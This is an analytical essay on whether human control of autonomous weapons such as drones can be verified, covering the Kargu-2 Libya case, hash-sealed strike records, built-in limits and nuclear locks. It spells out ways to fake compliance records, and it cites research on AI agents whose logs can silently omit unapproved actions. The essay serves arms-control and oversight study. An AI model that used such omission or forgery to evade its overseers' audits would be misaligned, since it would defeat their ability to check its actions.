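Nobody has established whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya, and the UN panel's wording in 2021 was more cautious than many accounts of it. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the relevant paragraphs, which describe how forces backing the government broke out of Tripoli in the spring of 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones "or" autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, pursued supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

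That last sentence describes how someone had set up the weapons. In these paragraphs, the panel did not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. It did mention "significant casualties", which journalists took to mean casualties among the retreating forces, but the phrase seems to refer to those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

Headlines nevertheless suggested that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. Experts read the text differently. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought it heavily implied that the weapons had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, accepted only that the Kargu-2 could be used in that way. He noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

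STM's denial did not settle the matter either. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Demir also rejected the allegation. He said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, but acknowledged that the autonomous capability was technologically possible. Turkish procedure also does not show what Libyan forces did with the drone.

According to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, war and the pandemic made it hard for the panel to visit the sites, so it worked mostly from a distance and relied on witnesses and social media. The article casts doubt on whether anyone could establish full autonomy without having intercepted the drones' radio signals. Even an intercept might not have been enough, because the absence of a signal could mean either that the drone was attacking autonomously or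 that someone had jammed its link, and an active link would show only that an operator could have intervened. Wreckage would not have helped much either, since the drone explodes when it hits its target and, according to Kallenborn, a Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like one used manually.

STM has since become more open about its drones, and now says that its swarms can detect and prioritise targets and carry out coordinated attacks autonomously. That makes the capability harder to deny, but it is not evidence of what happened in 2020. Altmann writes that forces may also have used early autonomous weapons in Ukraine in 2023, but this too is uncertain.

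### Is arms control for these weapons "technically unverifiable"?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, published in 2021 by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because "compliance could not be verified". Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code in other states' weapons, and the commission, which advised Congress and the president, expected states to refuse. It called such arms control "currently technically unverifiable" but asked the US defence and energy departments to develop the missing technology.

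The commission still seems right about inspecting weapons before use. Mittelsteadt's zones might work for a few large, expensive systems designed to be inspected, but they are much less promising for thousands of cheap drones whose software changes constantly.

Mittelsteadt objects that verification doesn't have to be perfect. He adopts a standard from the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze: inspectors should detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. The chance of discovery may also deter some violations. These are fair points, but Nitze's standard is less reassuring for software than for missiles. Secretly building enough missiles to matter takes time, while a state that already has 10,000 drones could convert them all to select their own targets with one update.

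The commission's argument that a treaty should be rejected because it could not be verified is weaker. It urged the United States to seek pledges from Russia and China that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and it thought these pledges could be stabilising even though it admitted that nobody could verify them. The two cases could be distinguished because governments have their own reasons to keep software away from nuclear launches, whereas a force whose radio links are jammed has a strong reason to let its drones attack alone. But if the distinction rests on incentives, the lack of verification cannot decide the question by itself.

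Altmann's criticism is more practical. He observes that governments have sometimes used alleged problems with verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control they disliked for other reasons. He agrees with the commission that inspectors cannot establish in advance what an uncrewed weapon can do. He would instead require human control of every attack and have inspectors check afterwards that this happened, using records the owner made at the time.

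## Can human control be checked after an attack?

Outsiders could check human control fairly well for attacks that a force has recorded and sealed, but hardly at all for attacks it kept off the record. The most detailed proposal is *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want autonomous weapons banned. Since inspectors can't rule out an autonomous mode in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking who ordered a particular strike. Their treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, with exceptions for some last-second defences against incoming missiles. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with few changes.

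### From the console to the treaty body

Suppose that the two-mode drone drops a bomb and flies home. The scheme would then work like this:

1. **The console records the order.** The control station stores the video and other data that the operator saw, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest putting these identities on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until just after the order to attack.
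2. **A "glass box" seals the recording.** This device, whose hardware and software anyone may examine, runs the whole file through a hash function. A common function such as SHA-256 turns hours of video into 64 characters. The glass box stores this hash code with the time of the order, and the two together form a "use of force identifier".
3. **The drone keeps its own record.** A glass box on board detects the release of the bomb and stores the time, along with a hash code of the drone's data. Immediately after the attack the console transmits its identifier to the drone, and the drone's glass box stores that too.
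4. **The treaty body collects the codes.** It gets only hash codes and times, which inspectors download on periodic visits or the state sends over a secure channel. The recordings stay with the state.
5. **Months later, the treaty body requests some recordings.** It picks attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann expects the delay to be no more than about a year.
6. **The treaty body checks them.** It computes the hash code again and compares it with the stored one. It confirms that the order came before the release, and that the drone's glass box holds the console's identifier, which shows that the two were in contact. Then someone has to watch the recording.

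The hash code makes the delay acceptable. No force will show its video to outsiders during a war, and without a code deposited at the time of the attack, nobody could tell whether a video handed over a year later was the original.

### An honest record and a false one

In an invented example, an operator watches a truck on a screen and orders a strike at 14:03:12, and the drone releases the bomb three seconds later. When the treaty body asks for the recording the following spring, the hash codes match and its timestamps are in the right order.

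On Tuesday the drone flies in its second mode, finds another truck and bombs it at 14:20:05 without an order. That evening the unit stages an order. An operator at the console plays back the drone's video and presses the button while the camera films. The hash code matches this recording because the glass box computed it from the staged version. But the glass box also time-stamped the order 21:40, more than seven hours after the bomb fell, which reveals the fraud. If the unit had instead edited Monday's genuine recording, the hash code would not have matched.

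A hash code shows that nobody has changed a file since it was sealed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes similar seals for the records of AI software, deliberately claims no more than that. The seal does not reveal falsehoods that entered the recording earlier. An operator could press the button every time the drone reports a target, without looking at the screen. The owner could feed the console false video, or have a program issue the order while an actor's hands rest on the controls. Forging such a scene in real time is much easier now than it was in 2013. The owner could also fly a drone that has no glass box, which is the simplest fraud.

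### When the drone is the bomb

Many attack drones, including the Kargu-2, explode on their targets, so nobody can download their data afterwards. In Altmann's variant, the drone sends its data to the control station just before it strikes, and the station computes and stores both hash codes.

This check is weaker because the drone needs a working radio link in its last seconds, when it is close to an enemy who may be jamming it, and because both records now come from equipment in the owner's hands. In Tuesday's fraud, the drone's clock contradicted the console. Without that clock, the unit could claim that the strike took place at 21:40, and the treaty body would need a witness or a satellite image to prove otherwise. Altmann lists rules for such weapons among the work still to do. This is a large gap because many of the drones now in use are of this type.

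### How many recordings to check

A treaty body could not watch every recording. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) defends the scheme he wrote with Altmann and suggests a quota of random checks alongside inquiries into suspicious events.

Checking a small random sample of attack recordings can be enough to find a violation. In a hypothetical example, a force records 1,000 attacks, 20 of which lacked a human order, and the treaty body checks 50 recordings at random. The chance that all 50 are clean is 980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 931/951, or about 0.355, so the treaty body has about a 64.5 percent chance of finding at least one illegal attack. If it checks 150 recordings, the chance rises to about 96 percent. These figures assume that reviewers always recognise a missing order.

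It also assumes that the force recorded its illegal attacks. If it left some of them out, the odds fall quickly:

| Illegal attacks in the log | Recordings in the log | Chance of finding one in 50 checks | Chance in 150 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1,000 | 64.5% | 96% |
| 10 of 20 | 990 | 41% | 81% |
| None | 980 | 0% | 0% |

In the last case, the treaty body could watch all 980 recordings and find nothing. A force that knowingly breaks the rule has good reason to aim for that outcome, so random checks are better at catching carelessness, or a unit acting against orders, than a policy of cheating.

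### Attacks that leave no record

Better cryptography doesn't help an auditor who reads only an agent's log detect actions omitted from it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for AI agents that send emails, assuming that whoever runs the agent can omit actions from its log. If an agent sends two approved emails and an unapproved one that is left out of the log, the log is identical to one from an agent that sent only the two approved emails. The auditor cannot tell which happened, however well the entries are sealed. Zhao also cites an experiment with a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The chain caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications when applied to the log that an agent's software kept about itself, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

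The same reasoning applies to attacks. A recording of one strike without an order proves a violation, but recordings that show no violation prove compliance only if someone other than the owner has a list of all the strikes. The glass box on the drone partly helps because its design is open and inspectors examine it from time to time, but the owner still decides which drones to send.

The side under attack could supply a list of strikes, since it knows where bombs fell, and the treaty body could look for matching identifiers. However, the identifiers in the 2013 design include a time but no location, so in a war with thousands of drone strikes a day, almost any report would match one. Gubrud's 2014 article mentions the possibility of adding locations. This would make the comparison far more useful, but it would also reveal to outsiders where the attacking force operates. The victims may also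 not know which weapon hit them, and their government may have reasons to invent a strike.

Wreckage is harder to fake. Gubrud and Altmann want every remotely operated weapon registered, so a wreck without a registration or a glass box would be evidence of a breach. Registration is feasible for a few hundred large aircraft, but Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), which examines what investigators could learn without sealed records. Kallenborn considers the inability to receive remote commands strong evidence that a drone was autonomous. Flight logs and images recovered from a wreck may also help, as may intercepted orders. He also treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not act autonomously, but this seems too confident for small drones, which may not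 need one. He acknowledges that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Two cases from the war in Ukraine show how much checking human control after an attack depends on luck and on who is willing to talk. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten drones near Bakhmut killed at least two soldiers whom AI had identified as targets. The public learned of this only in 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, described it as a one-off test. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that the drones flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack any target in a set area. Nobody watched the attack, and the company inferred what had happened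 after drones with human pilots arrived and found a couple of bodies. This small test stayed out of the news for about two years, although Gubrud and Altmann expected that states would struggle to hide the development and testing of militarily potent autonomous weapons.

The other case is a Russian strike on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* report, says Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as an established case of autonomous killing, but the finding comes from one of the warring parties. Software in a wreck can show what the drone was able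 to do, but investigators would need a Russian record to establish whether a person confirmed this target, and Russia has no obligation to seal or share one.

### Jamming, swarms and secrecy

If the enemy jams the link a second after the operator orders a strike, the console's identifier never reaches the drone, and an honest owner's record looks like that of an autonomous attack. A dishonest owner can blame jamming for a missing identifier. The treaty could remove the ambiguity by forbidding any attack without a live link. Gubrud and Altmann propose something close to this, an obligation for operators to refuse a weapon they cannot positively control. But a force then could not use its drones wherever jamming is heaviest.

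Swarms are easier to check in one respect. If each target needs its own order, a log showing that one person's key approved forty targets in a minute is suspicious. Altmann suggests looking for similar signs on the battlefield, such as reactions too fast for a person or more independent groups of drones than a force could have operators for. Kallenborn cautions that a mass of drones following pre-programmed routes can look much the same, so drones changing their behaviour in response to events would be stronger evidence.

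The scheme would require states to disclose much less than an inspection of source code would, but it still reveals more than the proposal acknowledges. The proposal describes the contents of a stolen database as only "strings of gibberish", but each identifier includes a time, so the list would show when and how often a force attacked. The proposal also calls for states to reveal selected details of an attack. With a single hash code for the whole recording, the treaty body can confirm a detail only if it has the entire file, so the glass box would have to seal the video, the commands and the identities separately. A year's delay may also be too short in a war that lasts several years, because the tactics and sensors in the recording could still be in use.

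The scheme barely addresses wars in which only one side has joined. Investigators could still check the member's recordings, but the member would be forgoing autonomous attacks and admitting inspectors while its enemy did neither. Investigators' only evidence about the enemy's attacks would be wreckage, witnesses and intercepted signals. Altmann argues that states should see a ban as serving their own security and would then want to demonstrate compliance. This is plausible for a state facing a false accusation, but less plausible for one that is losing the war.

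### What an approval proves

Even a perfect record proves only that a person pressed a button while certain images were on the screen, not what the person understood. Zhao makes the same point about the log of an employee approving an agent's emails.

Gubrud and Altmann's standard for understanding requires the commander to be able to distinguish combatants from civilians, and to weigh the harm, without relying on the machine's assessment, its target recognition or even its preprocessing of raw data. Read literally, this would exclude most modern sensors, which process an image before anyone sees it. Gubrud and Altmann also note that the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy made a person's "selection" of the target the crucial step without explaining what selection involves. It could mean moving a cursor to the target, or just saying "Go" when there is only one on the screen.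 They propose separate, unmistakable actions for selecting and for attacking. That would prevent some accidents and leave a clearer record, but a tired operator can perform both actions without thinking.

The recordings would be more useful for showing that an operator did not exercise judgment than for showing that one did. A blank screen, or an approval half a second after the target appeared, would be strong evidence against the operator. The best evidence that operators were thinking would be the strikes they refused, but the scheme seals records only of attacks, so a treaty body would also need records of refusals. This applies even more to decision-support systems, where the software has already shaped what the person sees and the approval may come hours before the strike.

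Zhao warns that requiring a person to approve every action separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. He prefers that a person approve a defined batch of actions. For the drone, one approval might cover every tank in a valley for the next hour. Gubrud and Altmann would reject this because they want a human decision for each use of force. Their rule is easier to check, but people may give each approval less thought.

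### Prototypes and the response of states

Nobody appears to have built or tested the complete system. A diagram of it went to the UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters in 2014. Gubrud conceded that year that the work had not received wide recognition. In 2024 Altmann still listed the glass boxes, the algorithms and a systematic study of cheating as things to develop. He argues that the cost would be negligible, since forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks and the necessary software already exists. The parts exist in other fields. For instance, *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a type of log for autonomous robots that fails verification if an intruder with full control of the machine deletes or alters an entry.

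States have shown little interest in making it possible to check human control after an attack. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have required "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents, leaving each force to investigate itself. It did not require a record of each attack. An earlier draft had asked that the effects of autonomous weapons be traceable "to those responsible for their use", though this would not have given outsiders access. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of this wording, which returned by July and was gone again in September.

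Some governments also dispute the rule that the records would be used to check. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, but a camera cannot record whether someone acted in good faith. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the expert group's text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that view, an officer could authorise a mission in the morning and the drone could choose its targets in the afternoon, so there would be no order to record for each strike.

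No treaty is in prospect after November, so there is no treaty body to hold the hash codes. Altmann suggests that states could start voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary to store the codes and vouch for recordings on request. Commercial time-stamping services already do something similar for other files. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then at least show that its recording of the operator dates from the day of the strike.

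## What limits can be built into a weapon?

Engineers can make a drone stop attacking after an hour, outside a certain valley or after its third strike, and they can make it wait for an order. It is much harder to make it attack only tanks, because the drone then has to recognize a tank. Sweijs and Romansky mention "constraining parameters" and "boundary conditions", hardcoded into a system, as ways to enforce norms in battle. Both terms cover both kinds of limit, but limits that require the drone to recognize its target are far less dependable.

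### The limits as a single rule

The UN drafts' limits on area, duration, targets and number of engagements fit into one rule, together with the requirement that a person approve each strike. The drone may fire only if

p ∈ A, t < T, c ∈ C, n < N and h = 1

Here p is the position and A the permitted area, t is the time and T the deadline, and c is the class the drone's software assigns to the target, which must be among the permitted classes C. The drone has made n attacks out of a maximum of N, and h is 1 if it has a valid human order and 0 if it doesn't. All five conditions must be met at the moment of firing. If the drone cannot determine whether one of them is met, a cautious designer has it treat that condition as false and not fire.

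Engineers implement the conditions in different ways:

- **Position:** The drone calculates where it is from satellite signals, usually with help from sensors that track its own movement. It then checks whether that point lies inside a boundary stored in its memory, known as a geofence. The check has to cover the target as well, since a drone inside the area can hit something outside it.
- **Time:** A clock on board needs no outside signal. A battery that runs down can serve as a cruder timer.
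- **Count:** The drone stores the number of attacks in memory that survives a loss of power. A drone that explodes on its target can only attack once anyway. In a swarm the drones would have to tell one another about each attack, so where radio is unreliable the commander can give each drone its own quota before launch.
- **Human order:** The control station uses a secret key to compute a code, which it attaches to the order, and the drone checks the code. The order should name a target and expire quickly, or an enemy could record it and send it again. A valid code proves only that someone with the key sent the order.
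- **Target class:** The recognition software gives each object a score for "tank", "truck" and so on. The drone treats the object as a tank if that score passes a threshold.

The drone measures its position, the time and the count, and it can check a code exactly, but it can only infer what the target is. Measurement errors usually have a known size, so if the position may be 20 metres off, a designer can draw the boundary 20 metres further in. There is no comparable margin for target recognition. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that performance can drop quickly in conditions that differ from the training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. They give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that repeated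 tuning for one region can make a system worse in others, even those it was originally trained on, and that such failures are hard to notice.

### Obeying the rule and breaking the norm

Suppose the rule permits attacks only on military vehicles. The drone's software recognises 95 percent of them and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. If the search area contains 100 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones, the software will mark 95 military vehicles and 100 civilian vehicles as military, so more than half of the vehicles it marks will be civilian.

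If the drone attacked every vehicle it had marked, more than half of its targets would be civilian. It would still have obeyed its rule, because the rule refers to the class that the software assigned, and the software assigned all 195 vehicles to the permitted class. A log of its decisions would show no violations of the rule. But the owner would have broken the norm behind the rule, which is that attackers should tell soldiers from civilians.

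A stricter threshold marks fewer civilian vehicles but misses more military ones. If the software recognised 60 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly marked only 0.1 percent of the civilian ones, it would mark 60 vehicles correctly and 10 wrongly. One in seven marked vehicles would still be civilian, and 40 military vehicles would go unmarked.

The measured limits can do more to reduce harm. If the commander chooses an area with the same 100 military vehicles but only 100 civilian ones, the original software makes about one mistake instead of 100. If the commander keeps the large area but caps the number of attacks at ten, the drone hits about five civilian vehicles. Both limits reduce the harm the software can do when it is wrong, even though it gets no better at recognising vehicles. An investigator can also check them without understanding the neural network. But choosing the area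 only helps if the commander knows roughly how many civilians are in it.

### Weapons that have to become harmless

Governments have required built-in limits for more than a century. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines has three such rules. An unanchored mine must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

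The first of these is close to what a rule for autonomous drones might need. It sets a time limit that starts when human control ends, so a navy can use the mine for as long as someone controls it. An equivalent rule today would require a drone to disarm itself a set time after it loses contact with its operator.

The convention had large loopholes. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every party to a war had joined the convention, so according to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it never strictly applied in any later war. The convention also covers only mines that explode on contact, not modern mines that a passing ship can set off without touching them. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that become binding through states' practice.

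*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's protocol on mines, applies its strictest standard to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that soldiers lay outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it when a component such as a battery is irreversibly exhausted. After 120 days, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work.

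To leave no more than one mine in 1,000 active when the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10 percent of them, the backup can fail in no more than 1 percent of those. This assumes that the same fault does not disable both. The backup is the better design in one respect, because a dead battery makes the mine safe without any mechanism having to act. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such devices only "to the extent feasible". It also let states delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years.

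### How well the devices worked

Self-destruct timers are much simpler limits than target recognition, yet they failed in the field far more often than their makers claimed.

The United States used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put their failure rate at 0.01 percent and cited proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines that left no live mines. At that rate, about 12 mines should have been left over from the war. In 2002 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that a contractor had recorded 1,977 while clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors.

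The US Department of Defense rejected the contractor's data as unreliable. The contractor had listed 746 duds of one anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432. This serious discrepancy remains unresolved. Even without that mine, the contractor listed 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected number. The Army's field manual gave a failure rate of 2 to 5 percent for scattered mines. An Army study in 2000 found that the anti-tank mine with the disputed count had dud rates above 7 percent with a short-duration fuze and above 10 percent with a long-duration one.

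The 1,977 duds would be about 1.7 percent of all the mines used in the war. The true rate was presumably higher, because these duds came from a single sector, but it may still have been within the 10 percent that the protocol later allowed. It is less clear how well the backup worked. The batteries were supposed to die within 90 to 120 days, but some of the contractor's staff thought they had seen mines explode without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and they suspected that the desert heat was the cause. In another American mine system, 40 percent of the anti-personnel mines were hazardous duds, according to court documents that Human Rights Watch cites.

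Israel's M85 bomblet is a small explosive that artillery shells scatter in large numbers. Governments regarded it as the best available design with a self-destruct mechanism, and most references gave its failure rate as below 1 percent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had hit in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent of the bomblets had failed to explode.

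They also worked out why the tests had been so misleading. Testers usually fired the bomblets onto hard ground, where the main fuze works well, so the self-destruct mechanism rarely had to operate. In combat, shells fired with larger charges spun faster, and the extra spin damaged some bomblets. The main fuze and the backup were also less independent than they seemed, because damage to a bomblet before it armed itself disabled both.

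King and colleagues concluded that a treaty based on a maximum failure rate would be impossible to verify accurately. Norwegian People's Aid, the mine-clearance group that published the study, points out that the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions did not exempt bomblets just because they had self-destruct mechanisms. The convention does exempt some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target, and has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. Inspectors can count and weigh submunitions much more easily than they can establish a failure rate.

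Some governments are now reconsidering that judgement. Lithuania has left the convention and argued that newer safety mechanisms reduce the danger to civilians. *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), from Norwegian People's Aid, responds that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the findings from Lebanon. The organisation campaigns against these weapons, so it is not neutral, but its arithmetic about scale is hard to dispute. Even a failure rate of 1 percent would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. A low failure rate would cause the same problem in a cheap drone that militaries use by the hundred thousand.

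### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the most elaborate built-in limits. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, describes how American designers prevent an accidental detonation. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. Two switches called stronglinks control the path through the barrier, and each lets energy through only after it receives its own pattern of electrical pulses.

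The first pattern represents human intent. Designers are not allowed to store it in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The second pattern usually comes from sensors that check whether the weapon is following its expected path, which for a ballistic missile includes leaving the atmosphere and re-entering it. If a switch receives the wrong pattern, it locks in the safe position. The weapon also has a "weaklink", a part that it needs to detonate but that fails in a fire or crash before the switches do.

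In terms of the drone's rule, the first switch checks for an order and the second checks a measured flight path, so neither has to recognise a target. The designers chose two different switches so that one flaw would be unlikely to defeat both. The M85 lacked this independence. Before the weapon receives its signals, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident.

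This system protects against accidents, but not against a thief who knows the pattern, which isn't classified. A separate lock, the permissive action link, guards against unauthorised use. According to US Air Force doctrine, it prevents anyone from arming or firing the weapon without an authorised code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) uses unclassified sources to reconstruct how the locks work. Recent codes have six or twelve digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. If it allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly.

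The locks were originally meant to keep American nuclear weapons stationed with allies in Europe under American control. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962, but installation was slow, and in 1974 some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none. The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined and relied on the army, the KGB and a political officer to watch one another.

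Even a working lock does not restrain the people at a weapon if they all know the code. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintains that until 1977 crews of America's Minuteman missiles had to set a panel to eight zeros before they could launch, and that they all knew this code. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Pentagon told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Today the codes for these missiles come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

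### Limits in exported equipment

The nuclear locks worked, when they did, because one party had the weapon and another had the code. Exports can create the same separation.

Ordinary satellite navigation receivers have a built-in limit that stops them from giving a position at high speed. Manufacturers include it because export rules treat an airborne receiver that works at more than 600 metres per second as missile technology. A missile builder therefore cannot simply buy an ordinary receiver and install it. But engineers can now write a receiver's functions in software and leave the limit out.

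Suppliers can also limit a complete weapon. In December 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. Less than a year later the United States changed its policy and supplied some of these missiles, which Ukraine fired. The modification enforced American policy at the time but would not have restricted the United States itself.

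A supplier could do the same with the two-mode drone by leaving out the second mode or requiring a code to unlock it. The buyer would have to worry that the supplier might withhold the code or a repair during a war, so a large state would probably build its own drone instead.

### Overriding the software in flight

Designers can restrict what a neural network does without understanding how it works. They can let the network propose actions for a drone and have a much simpler program, the monitor, check each one before the drone carries it out. If the monitor predicts that an action would break a limit, it blocks the action and substitutes a safe one that the designers prepared in advance. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

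The US Air Force has used the idea on F-16 fighters since 2014. A computer compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the computer takes the controls and pulls up. On a drone, the monitor could check the position, the time, the count and the order. It would resemble the checkpoint that Mittelsteadt proposed for inspectors, and a military could test it far more thoroughly than it could test a neural network.

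A monitor has to act early enough to prevent a violation. If a drone needs 60 metres to turn round, the monitor has to start the turn at least 60 metres before the boundary. The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. This is easy for the F-16, which can climb. A drone that has run out of time over enemy territory could fly home, destroy itself, or land where the enemy might capture it, and the designers have to decide in advance which is safest.

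Geofences already exist on civilian drones. For years, the Chinese manufacturer DJI blocked its drones from flying near airports and other sensitive places. In January 2025 it replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. The drones could still enforce the old boundaries, but the company had decided that enforcement was no longer its responsibility.

An abort function lets an operator call off an attack that has already begun, provided there is enough time left. A hypothetical loitering munition that dives from 500 metres at 50 metres per second takes ten seconds to reach its target. It needs two seconds to pull out of the dive, the operator needs a second and a half to notice a problem and react, and the radio link adds half a second. If a child runs into the camera's view less than four seconds before impact, the operator cannot stop the attack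 in time.

Designers also have to choose what a weapon does when its communications link fails. If a drone attacks unless an operator tells it to stop, it will carry on when the enemy jams the link. Requiring continuous permission to attack preserves human control under jamming, because the drone breaks off when it loses the signal. A manufacturer could describe both designs in the same words, since both let the operator abort an attack.

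A monitor does little to improve target recognition. It can enforce a minimum score for the target, but it cannot check whether the score is right. Some monitors block an attack when an image appears to differ from the training data. That is useful, but detecting the difference is another inference and can also be wrong.

### Jammed signals, later changes and the owner's keys

A limit on where a drone may fire becomes less reliable when jamming forces the drone to infer its position instead of measuring it. Without a satellite signal, the drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows as it flies. It can also compare the ground below with stored images, which requires image recognition much like that used to identify a tank. An enemy can also broadcast false signals that make the drone calculate the wrong position without detecting the error. Holding fire is the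 safest response when the position is uncertain, but an enemy could then stop the drone from firing just by jamming it.

Later changes are hard to prevent because a force needs to set a different area and deadline for each mission. An owner could leave the mechanism untouched but set the area to an entire country and the deadline to next year. A useful norm would therefore have to cap these values as well as require the mechanism, as the mine protocol does with its limits of 30 and 120 days. Designers could build a maximum flight time into hardware and let commanders choose any shorter time. A cap on area is harder to choose, since ten square kilometres may be empty desert or the centre of a city.

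Caps on the values don't help if the owner switches the drone to its second mode, in which it stops checking for an order.

The most basic problem with built-in limits is that the government that owns the weapon usually controls them. A limit can stop a malfunction, a thief or a soldier who disobeys orders, but it does much less to stop a government that wants to remove it and employs engineers who can. An outside party would have to control the limit for it to bind the government, and few governments would accept a foreign power or an international body that could switch off their weapons during a war.

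### The cost in military effectiveness

Commanders can reasonably object that a limit may stop a weapon from working when they need it. An enemy who learns the limits can move tanks out of the permitted area, wait for the deadline to pass or jam the link. The stricter threshold in the vehicle example let 40 military vehicles escape, and some of them might later kill the commander's own soldiers.

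The US military raised the same objection to the nuclear locks. Bellovin says that officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared the locks would make weapons less reliable. Reliability remains a concern in official policy. The US Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the order that governs these controls, requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as unauthorised use.

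But the generals eventually accepted the locks, because they could then station nuclear weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. A limit can make a weapon more useful if its owner also fears losing control of it. In the Gulf War, for example, GAO found that some American commanders were reluctant to use mines in areas that their own or allied troops might have to cross. Units advanced through American minefields without knowing it, and officers later asked for mines that they could switch on and off. A drone that reliably disarms itself after an hour would similarly let troops move into an area on schedule.

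The reply also applies to limits that commanders can adjust. A force can set a wide area in open sea and a narrow one near a town, and an enemy who doesn't know the settings can't easily exploit them.

A force's own interest in keeping a limit is much weaker when the limit protects only civilians on the enemy's side or requires a human order. A commander whose radio links fail every day gains nothing in battle from a drone that can't attack without its operator's order. To keep that limit, the force needs a reason other than its own convenience, such as the law, the loyalty of its allies or the prospect of a penalty.

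## Can a supplier limit how armed forces use its AI?

A supplier can enforce limits on military use of its AI while the AI runs on the supplier's own computers. Once it hands over a copy, it has little more than a contract to rely on, and it may never learn that the customer has broken the terms. Even a supplier with full technical control can enforce its terms only until the customer switches to another supplier.

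Most of the disputes so far concern large language models, which armed forces use to analyse intelligence, write software and plan operations. The two-mode drone would recognise its targets with a much smaller onboard program. A language model's terms of use therefore matter more for decision-support systems than for the drone, although armed forces could also use such a model to direct where drones fly.

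### The supplier's tools

A supplier's simplest tool is a contract that lists forbidden uses. The contract doesn't help the supplier detect a breach, but a supplier that learns of one from someone else has grounds to complain or end the agreement.

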